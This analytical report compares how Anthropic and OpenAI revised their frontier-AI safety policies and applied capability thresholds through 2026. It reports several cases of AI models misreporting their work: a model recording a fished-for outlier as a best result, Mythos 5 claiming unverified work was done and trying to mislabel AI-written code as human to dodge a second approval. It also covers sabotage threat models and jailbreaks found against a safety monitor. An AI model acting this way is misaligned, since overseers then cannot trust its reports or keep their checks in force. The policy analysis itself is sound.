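Opus 4.5 had passed the four-hour or eight-hour mark on every task that had one. Anthropic stopped reporting most tasks with a maximum score because recent models all did about equally well on them. By June 2026, the compiler task was the only one that no model had solved at the level Anthropic had set. The company continued to publish scores for comparison but no longer used them to decide whether a model had reached the threshold.

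The scores were also less reliable than they appeared, because they depended on how Anthropic ran the tests. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup on the first task with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools. With an experimental scaffold it achieved 427-fold, which moved it from below the eight-hour mark to well above the 40-hour one. In June 2026 Anthropic found that it had been running the language-model training task on different types of processor, which affected every earlier score. When it repeated the test on one type, the score for Opus 4 rose from about 3× to 3.95×. The model had therefore been almost at the 4× mark in May 2025, although the published figure put it a quarter below. The correction doesn't change the upward trend, but it shows that a test meant to give an early and cautious warning had little margin.

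### Sabotage reports in place of a clear answer

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The company also published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

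Sabotage reports address the danger that a model used throughout an AI company might secretly work against it, for example by influencing how its successors are trained or tampering with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. Each report sets out how this could happen, what the company knows about the model's abilities and tendencies, and what monitoring would catch. This is close to the affirmative case that the policy would have required if the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic also had ASL-3 security in place, so it did most of what the rule required while maintaining that the rule did not yet apply.

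That is a sensible response to an unclear result, and stricter than declaring the threshold unreached. But Anthropic handled its doubts about research differently from its doubts about weapons. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold, so it treated the model as having reached it. With Opus 4.6, it found ruling out the research threshold difficult and subjective, but ruled it out anyway. Both decisions fit the policy's text, since a threshold that is difficult to rule out can still be ruled out. Still, treating Opus 4.6 as having reached the threshold would have required Anthropic to write the sabotage report, which it instead wrote voluntarily, and to check formally that the model was still far from the next threshold.

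### From one junior researcher to two years of progress in one

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with two separate thresholds. The change came in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview.

One threshold in the new text covers models that a company relies on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic describes this threshold as similar in spirit to the old one and believes that several past models would have reached it. The new text was stricter in this respect, because Anthropic stopped arguing about whether its models had crossed the threshold and accepted that they had. When a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic must describe the risk in its published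 reports, which it was already doing.

The other threshold covered automated research and was much higher than the old one. A model reached it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". A model that could do a junior researcher's job might fall far short of this. Since 2025 the policy had included a threshold for dramatic acceleration, but it was now the only research threshold.

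The new definition was ambiguous, because "two years of progress in one" could mean that AI systems improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, chose the first meaning. In its example, more computing power makes training three times as effective in a normal year, and better methods make it three times as effective again, for a total gain of 9×. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81×.

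Now suppose that AI tools make researchers twice as productive, so that methods improve twice as fast. In one year they improve by 3 × 3, or 9×. Computing power still grows by only 3×, because it depends on chips and data centres. The total gain is 27×, which is one and a half normal years of progress. The company has reached the threshold if it is about productivity, but not if it is about overall progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, since researchers need computing power to test their extra ideas and the easiest improvements come first.

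Anthropic called the change a clarification, which is fair on this point, since most people would not have taken "AI progress" in the original sentence to mean the output of each researcher. But version 3.1 also added a second way to reach the threshold, in which models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also replaced the baseline, which had been the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If progress has sped up since 2024 for other reasons, such as higher spending, the new baseline is harder to double. In the changelog, Anthropic acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the definition but does not say that the baseline is one of them.

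### Whether Mythos Preview reached the threshold

Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview five days after version 3.1 took effect. It concluded that the model had not reached the research threshold, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". The automated tests were no longer useful, so it relied on staff experience, surveys and the overall trend in capabilities.

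In the survey closest to the old threshold, 18 people judged whether the model could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Respondents said the model was weak in several areas, including managing a vague task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, and checking its own work. With the previous release, the numbers fell after Anthropic discussed the question further with respondents. Anthropic held no such discussion this time, but suspected that one would have lowered the numbers again.

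This survey is weak evidence in either direction. It had only 18 respondents, all employees of the company whose model was being assessed, and a question about replacing a colleague leaves a lot to interpretation. Follow-up discussions can correct misunderstandings, but they can also bias the result if the company questions only the people who gave the inconvenient answer, and respondents may sense which answer it hopes for. It would be better to fix the wording beforehand, ask everyone the same follow-up questions, and publish the answers from before and after. Even so, one of the 18 respondents believed that Mythos Preview met the definition Anthropic had used until six weeks earlier, under which the company would have faced a harder decision.

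In a separate survey, technical staff estimated that they were, on average, about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as with no AI. That gain would easily have passed a threshold based on productivity, but Anthropic estimated that the effect on overall progress was below 2×, and that reaching 2× would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

In the simple example above, researchers who were four times as productive would improve methods by 81× in a year. The usual 3× from computing power would bring the total to 243×, or two and a half normal years of progress, which is over the threshold. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on its view that extra research output has rapidly diminishing returns. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, its figures imply that a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 30%. This could well be right, because large experiments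 are expensive and people who write code four times as fast do not have four times as many good ideas. But Anthropic published its conclusion without its estimate of diminishing returns, so outsiders can't check the most important step in its reasoning.

The trend in capabilities raised a similar difficulty. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single score for each model and compares the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. With Mythos Preview included, the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the comparison began. On its own, that looks like the doubling the threshold describes, but Anthropic argued that AI had not caused the acceleration. The people responsible for the main advances said in interviews with the company that the models available at the time had not helped them much. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence,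 but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

Anthropic's main reason was that its staff had used the model every day for weeks, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgment after talking to employees and watching their work. To support it, Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments on identical code to try to get a lucky measurement, then recorded an outlier as a new best result. Such examples are useful because readers can judge them for themselves, but they show only that the model has weaknesses. A model with serious weaknesses could still speed up research a great deal.

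### The same judgment for Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 with somewhat better evidence. The model scored 161.3 on the combined measure, against 158.9 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview had started a cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend, but it was above it by about the same amount. This is a reasonable test, though only two months separated the announcements and the scores' margins of error overlap. Anthropic's internal measures of acceleration also showed less than a doubling, but the company kept most of them private for competitive reasons.

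METR also tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and thought the model probably could not "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But it reported that the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and that a more confident judgment would require more time and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic described these findings as consistent with its own. They are, but METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, so its agreement is less independent than it might appear.

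Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of the model by its staff. In 41 of them the model presented an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. In another case, the model found that code written by an AI agent needed two human approvals and tried to label the code as a person's work so that it would need only one, but a permission check stopped it. Anthropic lists this incident among the ways the model falls short of a competent researcher, which makes the risk from its research ability look smaller. But the incident is also a small example of the behavior that the sabotage threshold concerns, so it makes the risk of sabotage look larger.

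Anthropic changed the definition again a month later. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), progress must be at least double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest sustained rate ever observed without significant help from AI. Suppose that human researchers are running out of ideas and that progress without AI would fall from 9× a year to 3×, but AI tools keep it at 9×. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, which could have met the threshold under version 3.1 but doesn't under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI, and that steady progress doesn't indicate one. The explanation is clear and the changelog describes the change fully, but the change still relaxes the threshold, since a company that depended on AI for half its progress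 could remain below it indefinitely.

Most of Anthropic's other releases have not needed a fresh judgment. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were less capable than Mythos Preview, so the company reasoned that they could not have reached a threshold that Mythos Preview had not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, makes a similar comparison with Fable 5. This reasoning is logically sound and saves effort, but an error about one frontier model would carry over to every weaker model judged against it.

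### A new definition for novel weapons

Anthropic's policy has a second, higher weapons threshold, for models that could help create new weapons worse than known ones. In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately funded teams of experts to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In April, Anthropic admitted that "under a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, because they make almost any scientist more productive. Anthropic said it had not meant this, judged the model by the intended meaning, and said it would probably revise the text.

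The revision came in version 3.3 on 26 May, two weeks before the release of Fable 5. A model now reaches the threshold if it can replace the rare human expertise that is the main obstacle to developing such weapons. With the model, a well-funded team must be able to complete the whole process without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need. According to notes in version 3.4, there are only hundreds of these specialists, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline avoids the problem of measuring each model against its rivals.

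The new definition is stricter about harm because it includes weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, while the old one required far worse. However, a model must now replace a top specialist to meet it, rather than just assist significantly, and this looser standard decided the outcome for Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and would materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a new biological weapon. This description is very close to the old definition, but Anthropic decided that the model was near the new threshold and had not crossed it.

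The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the new threshold came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against an engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were not. Two of the three non-specialist teams did better than all three specialist teams. Graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This is almost a direct test of the threshold, and it suggests that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge in at least one field. But there were only six teams, and if specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would still take the top two places about one time in five by chance. Every team also had access to the model, so the exercise couldn't show how the specialists would have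 done without it.

Anthropic gave more weight to other results. In a trial where five teams planned a biological attack, every plan had critical gaps. Experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas, made plans too complicated, and carried out requests even when it had noticed flaws in them. These findings are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a leading specialist, but they would not have been enough under the 2025 rule. That rule required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, which it could not do for a model near the border. Version 3.0 replaced this requirement with an overall judgment. That change affected the outcome for Mythos 5 more than any change to the definition did.

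The practical consequences were limited because Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research, much as it had planned to do for models over the threshold. But Anthropic thought that a highly capable state that tried hard would have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected model, for instance by stealing its weights. It did not think that states were prioritising this, or that the risk was higher than for other models already on the market. The comparison with other models is an argument about marginal risk, and it does not reduce the danger from the model itself.

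### Two decisions about hacking without a written threshold

The best-known release decisions of 2026 did not depend on any of these thresholds. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. It solved all 35 of Anthropic's hacking challenges on every attempt. In an outside test, it was the first model to complete a simulated company network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours.

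Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, so its most cautious release decision to that point rested entirely on its own judgment. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 2.1 had listed them as a capability to keep assessing and had suggested limited or gradual release for models that were good at them. Version 3.0 dropped that passage six weeks before Anthropic limited a release in this way.

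Some people doubted that such caution was necessary. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. But a benchmark that several models have nearly mastered can't show which of them is more dangerous in practice.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, although its underlying model was slightly better at hacking than the one the company had withheld in April. The decision changed because of new safeguards, not a lower estimate of the danger. In April, Anthropic monitored its partners' use of the model for misuse but blocked nothing, so that they could do their defensive work. Fable 5 came with classifiers that detect requests about hacking and, in Anthropic's apps, pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so an ordinary user who asks for help with an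 attack gets roughly the older model's abilities. According to The Decoder, the classifiers left more than 95% of sessions unaffected. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, which lacks these safeguards, to a small number of vetted partners.

The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic's rule was roughly that the public should not have access to hacking abilities at the level of Mythos Preview unless safeguards reliably block their misuse. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks", but it had published no such threshold. Outsiders can only infer the rule from what the company did, and they can't tell what level of ability triggers it or how reliable the safeguards must be. Anthropic described the Fable 5 safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible to break, and there is no published standard for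 judging whether that is good enough.

Governments can also override a developer's release decision. The software company Bike4Mind reports in *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Anthropic suspended access to both versions on 12 June, three days after launch, because of a US export-control order. If this is correct, the order kept the model from the public after Anthropic's own criteria had allowed its release.

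Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement since then. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes one model with two levels of safeguards. According to its launch announcement of 9 November, Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version. Whole categories of organisation could therefore request access to a Mythos model by November, whereas Anthropic had offered it to chosen partners in April. The written policy still had no threshold for cyberattacks when Anthropic last revised it in July.

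## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the first models rated High

From December 2023 to September 2026, OpenAI judged its models by two versions of its Preparedness Framework, while Anthropic used nine versions of its own policy in roughly the same period. OpenAI's criteria changed mostly in the April 2025 rewrite. Later changes came from how the company interpreted the text.

### Two scales with the same labels

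In the first version, a beta dated 18 December 2023, OpenAI (2023) tracked four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without human help. OpenAI rated each danger low, medium, high or critical. It gave each model a pre-mitigation score, from tests without safeguards, and a post-mitigation score, from the same tests with safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below. OpenAI (2025) still described this as its rule in February 2025, about ten weeks before replacing it.

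Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no post-mitigation score. A model has High capability if it could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create a new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

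The same model with the same safeguards could be rated medium under the beta and High under version 2. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 70 of 100 questions about making a known biological weapon, enough to help someone with basic training. OpenAI then trains it to refuse, and it answers only 5. Under the beta, its pre-mitigation score is high, but the refusals could lower its post-mitigation score to medium, and OpenAI could release it. Under version 2, it has High capability regardless of its safeguards, because it still has the knowledge, but OpenAI could release it if it judged the safeguards sufficient.

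OpenAI's old risk label described the danger left after safeguards, while the new one describes a model's ability before them. This makes a common description of the change misleading, even though each half of it is accurate. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk".

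The new method is also better in one respect, because it accounts for users who try to get around safeguards. Suppose a user finds a way of phrasing requests that gets the refusing model to answer 68 of the 100 questions. Testers who only repeat the original questions will miss this. The beta did call for testing the worst known case, so a careful tester would have looked for such tricks, but OpenAI now calls the old approach "flawed". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees, arguing that safeguards usually work when someone simply asks the question and fail when someone tries to get around them.

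OpenAI's rewritten framework no longer describes how much danger may remain. Previously, a medium score for weapons meant that the released model could help existing experts but not people with basic training. The new wording, "sufficiently minimize," has no such definition. The LessWrong post objects that the phrase would suit any level of capability, since sufficiently minimizing a risk is always enough by definition. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calls the rewrite "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but says it is not a functional change, because both versions allow OpenAI to release a dangerous model once safeguards have dealt with the danger. He is right about the overall structure, but whether OpenAI relaxed the rule in practice depends on how much remaining risk it accepts, which the text does not specify.

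### Where the thresholds moved

OpenAI also rewrote the abilities that count as High and Critical, and these changes are easier to judge.

| Threshold | Beta | Version 2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, High | An expert can develop a new threat, or someone with basic training can make a known one | Someone with a basic technical background can make a known biological or chemical one | Relaxed |
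| Weapons, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, anyone at all can make a known one, or the model can do the whole job with laboratory tools | The same, without "anyone at all" | Relaxed |
| Hacking, High | Finds high-value flaws in hardened targets unaided, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Similar or slightly tightened |
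| Hacking, Critical | Finds and exploits flaws across all software, or invents and executes new attacks from a goal alone | The same, but across "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tightened |
| AI research, Critical | Does AI research fully autonomously, for example finding a way to halve the computing power needed | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time for several months | Relaxed |

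The wording of version 2 suggests that OpenAI weakened the weapons thresholds, although Mowshowitz thinks it strengthened them. The beta rated a model High if it could help an expert develop even a weak new threat, because OpenAI saw this as an early sign of catastrophic ones. Under version 2, a model that gives such help but is little use to a novice would be below High, and OpenAI could release it without the safeguards for that level. Version 2 does have a firmer baseline, the tools available in 2021, which doesn't shift when rivals release new models.

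The AI research threshold moved furthest. Mowshowitz points out that if a generation takes four weeks and OpenAI waits several months to confirm the pace, at least three generations will have passed before it knows. OpenAI intends the pace measure as a backstop to the first one, the superhuman researcher, but he considers that one far too high as well. The beta barred the release of any model that remained high in autonomy. Version 2's general rule still requires sufficient safeguards before release, but the only specific safeguard it lists for High in AI research is security against theft and misuse of access.

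### Persuasion leaves, and research categories arrive

OpenAI removed the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is slightly odd, since medium was the ceiling in its main release rule, but that ceiling only meant "not high", which a single threshold can express. Mowshowitz regrets the loss because a chart with four levels let outsiders see when a model was approaching the threshold.

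Removing persuasion was a more substantive change. In the beta, a model rated High in persuasion if it could be as influential as someone able to change opinion across a whole country, and OpenAI could not release such a model until safeguards lowered its score. Version 2 has no equivalent threshold. OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), moved the subject to its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

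Mowshowitz replies that the last criterion misses how persuasion works. Harm that builds up slowly may look remediable, but people whom a model has persuaded may not want to remedy it. He accepts that society should deal with everyday propaganda, but says this can't cover the beta's critical level, a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. The LessWrong post also criticises OpenAI severely, but it supports dropping persuasion, while expressing some worry about manipulation and deception. The two disagree about whether the extreme case is likely enough to test for in advance. Testing for it would have taken OpenAI little effort compared with building safeguards, which favours keeping persuasion at least among the dangers it studies.

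The list OpenAI created for that purpose has five research categories: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests (sandbagging), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. None has a High or Critical threshold. OpenAI said that the threats were too poorly understood to measure rigorously, and that studying nuclear weapons properly requires classified information. Mowshowitz accepts the point about classified information but thinks autonomy and self-replication were already developing too fast for a list without thresholds. In the beta framework, the ability to survive and replicate in the wild was enough to rate a model Critical. Version 2 says only that OpenAI may convert self-replication into a tracked category.

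### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The beta had no provision for responding to competitors. Under version 2, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other company's.

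OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk in the world and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The clause has tighter conditions than the exception Anthropic added in 2024, and the promise to announce its use is valuable. The LessWrong post expresses doubt that OpenAI will stay more protective than a rival, but supports the clause, partly because it might make the company readier to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. The requirement to stay more protective is the weakest condition, because almost any safeguard meets it if the rival has none. The clause therefore depends mainly on its limit on overall risk, which OpenAI can't assess without knowing a good deal about another company's model and its users.

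Rivals also affect the judgment of whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, which has drawn less attention. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, makes a recommendation on this. In every such assessment it must take into account "the baseline risk from other deployments", including other models that have crossed the same thresholds and the safeguards on them. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker protection because of what competitors have released, without formally using the clause or having to make an announcement.

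### Footnote 6 and other changes missing from the changelog

Version 2 has a twelve-item changelog in an appendix. The changelog covers persuasion, the new levels, the competitor clause and the end of regular safety drills, but omits footnote 6. That footnote concerns models that OpenAI makes from an existing one by fine-tuning it (training it further), distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it) or quantizing it (storing its weights less precisely). If the original was below High, the new model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly.

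This is sensible for most such models. A smaller copy is usually weaker than the original, and fully testing every variant would take time away from testing more important models. But fine-tuning can also make a model much better at one task. OpenAI gave this as a reason for testing specially trained versions in the beta, where it promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. Under the footnote, OpenAI needs a reason to suspect a significant increase before it takes extra measures, and testing is the most reliable way to find such a reason. The footnote is a silent revision by the definition used here, but its effect has shrunk because it does not cover models made from one already rated High, and OpenAI has rated its main models High in biology since July 2025.

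The changelog also omits other changes that are at least as important. In the beta, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the test results and the safeguards. Version 2 provides for outside testing only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and when it is "available and feasible". OpenAI also dropped its rule that it would test whenever a model's effective compute had more than doubled, and it removed the open-ended category for dangers nobody had yet identified. Mowshowitz warns readers not to rely on the changelog.

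According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI had ignored its promises about audits and specially trained test versions, which makes the new text "weaker but more honest". If so, the rewrite relaxed the written rule without changing what OpenAI did. It also removed promises that outsiders could have used to judge the company's conduct.

### GPT-4.1 and shorter testing

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, the day before version 2 of the framework, and published no system card for it. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, which was plausible because it released the more capable o3, with a system card, that same week. The beta version of the framework mentioned system cards as an existing practice but did not require them. It committed OpenAI to making the framework's reports visible to staff and the board, but not to the public.

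In Version 2, OpenAI does promise to publish results "for major deployments", and when announcing it the company said it would publish its findings with each frontier release. It gave o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but defined neither "major" nor "frontier", so it can wait until a model is finished to decide whether the promise applies. GPT-4.1 was a significant new product for most customers, and OpenAI could have settled the matter with a short card stating which earlier model it resembled and why.

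The Financial Times reported in the same month that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine its newest models, down from months. The beta set no minimum testing time, so short tests did not violate it. But a low score from a short test is less convincing, because testers have less time for elicitation. Critics of version 2 shared this concern. Mowshowitz referred to recent releases after very short testing, and the LessWrong post argued that OpenAI had rushed tests to meet launch dates it did not want to move. The post suggested that a company unwilling to delay should instead assume that its models are somewhat more capable than the tests show.

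OpenAI had begun improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and wanted tests that could keep up. Version 2 therefore relies on automated tests with pass marks that OpenAI sets in advance. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is not High and recommend no further action. The group can also request a "deep dive", which is slower work by human experts. Automated tests are easier to repeat on successive models, which helps consistency, but a model can now complete the process without any expert studying it for long.

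### The first High ratings

In July 2025, OpenAI released its first system rated High, ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The rating was for biology. OpenAI described the rating as precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It has treated the GPT-5 models the same way.

Test results from a later model show why the evidence was hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares several recent models on 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, and all of them scored above the median expert's 22.1%. But on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, none reached the median expert's 42%. Neither test involved a novice trying to make anything, which is what the threshold describes. When OpenAI decides on a rating, it counts refusals as correct answers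 so that declining to answer doesn't make a model appear less capable. The test results made it reasonable for OpenAI to assign the biology rating as a precaution.

OpenAI relied more on measurement for its first High rating in cybersecurity. It had concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, was very capable at hacking but below the High threshold, and predicted that a model would cross it soon. It released the successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High. OpenAI had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding serious flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a pass mark. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

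| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking challenges | Finds and exploits flaws in prepared puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Repeatedly exploits real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Completes whole attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the necessary consistency. OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench, where each model attempted 34 challenges three times each. A gap of three percentage points is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The improvement on Cyber Range is more convincing, but a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 tries, and four of the 15 scenarios were new. Of the other 11, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10, GPT-5.2-Codex 8, and the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 9. OpenAI also ran both older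 Codex models on the new scenarios, so readers can at least separate changes in the test from changes in the models.

Outside tests gave mixed results. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its simulated network attacks, against 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI had not rated High, succeeded in all of them when Irregular ran it with its own software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a harder set that tested planning over many stages. The American government's AI testing centre, by contrast, observed the model still making progress on difficult problems after tens of hours.

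The test results led OpenAI to rate the model High as a precaution. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model had reached the threshold, but did not claim that it had. It considered the three tests necessary but not sufficient, since none included a well-defended network with people watching it. In its announcement, quoted by Fortune (2026), it repeated that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. OpenAI was stricter than it had to be under version 2, which lets the Safety Advisory Group weigh all the evidence and ask for more research before deciding. In March, OpenAI extended the cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model to have them.

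### What OpenAI accepted as sufficient

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex also showed what OpenAI meant by "sufficiently minimize" in practice. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a two-stage monitor for conversations. A fast classifier picked out anything about cybersecurity, and a second model, the safety reasoner, rated how dangerous it was. OpenAI could then block the answer, pass the request to a weaker model or investigate the account. Logged-in users had the advanced abilities unless the monitor flagged them, and people who did legitimate security work could verify their identity to keep their access.

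OpenAI asked specialists to look for universal jailbreaks of its safety reasoner, and in 1,375 hours they found six complete and 14 partial ones. In another 2,151 hours, testers found 132 cases that the reasoner failed to block. The UK's AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoner caught 77.8% of the dangerous requests and 88.8% of the dangerous answers.

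OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks were "not blocking", meaning they did not have to delay the release, and that it would fix them afterwards. It argued that jailbreaks took effort to find, that people who used them would still face detection and bans, and that it could respond quickly. Banning accounts works against hackers, who need to use a model many times, but works less well against someone who needs a single answer. OpenAI also uses the same safety reasoner to flag accounts for investigation, so a jailbreak that fools it may also weaken account bans. However, OpenAI uses other signals too, and it published only a summary of its internal report.

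It is unclear whether the beta would have allowed this release. Repeating the hacking tests with the safeguards on would probably have produced much lower scores, but using the jailbreaks might have brought the scores close to the original. The evidence OpenAI published in 2026 was far more informative than a single post-mitigation score, but OpenAI did not state what rate of jailbreaks or missed requests would have stopped the release.

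### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need safeguards against misalignment?

OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards dealt with people misusing the model. Version 2 of the framework also calls for protection against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. If such a model were good at hacking and widely used inside OpenAI, it might escape its restrictions or disable the systems that monitor it. The framework therefore requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cybersecurity capability.

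OpenAI did not claim to have met this requirement for GPT-5.3-Codex. It wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a task such as a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, so it concluded that the requirement did not apply.

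The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore possibly a new California law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said proxy tests and its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

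The dispute is about one row of a table in version 2. One column describes the risks of High cybersecurity capability, and the next lists the required safeguards. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the risk column, where they introduce the danger of a model evading OpenAI's controls. The safeguard column requires protection against misalignment but does not include that condition.

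OpenAI's reading has some support. Safeguards exist to deal with risks, and the only misalignment risk in that row involves long-range autonomy. The LessWrong post is useful evidence because it predates the dispute by ten months and its author had no wish to help OpenAI. It says that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers the safeguards, and a footnote adds that they may apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy. Mowshowitz, writing at about the same time, took the requirement as unconditional. The requirement was therefore already ambiguous before OpenAI offered its reading in 2026.

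However, an appendix to version 2 is evidence against OpenAI's reading. It lists claims that a developer can use to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". To support this claim, OpenAI is supposed to have tests of long-range autonomy showing that the model can't act alone as the threat model describes. The framework thus already requires OpenAI to demonstrate a model's lack of autonomy as part of the case that the safeguards are sufficient. On OpenAI's reading, the company can skip that case for such a model, which would leave the first claim on the list with almost no purpose.

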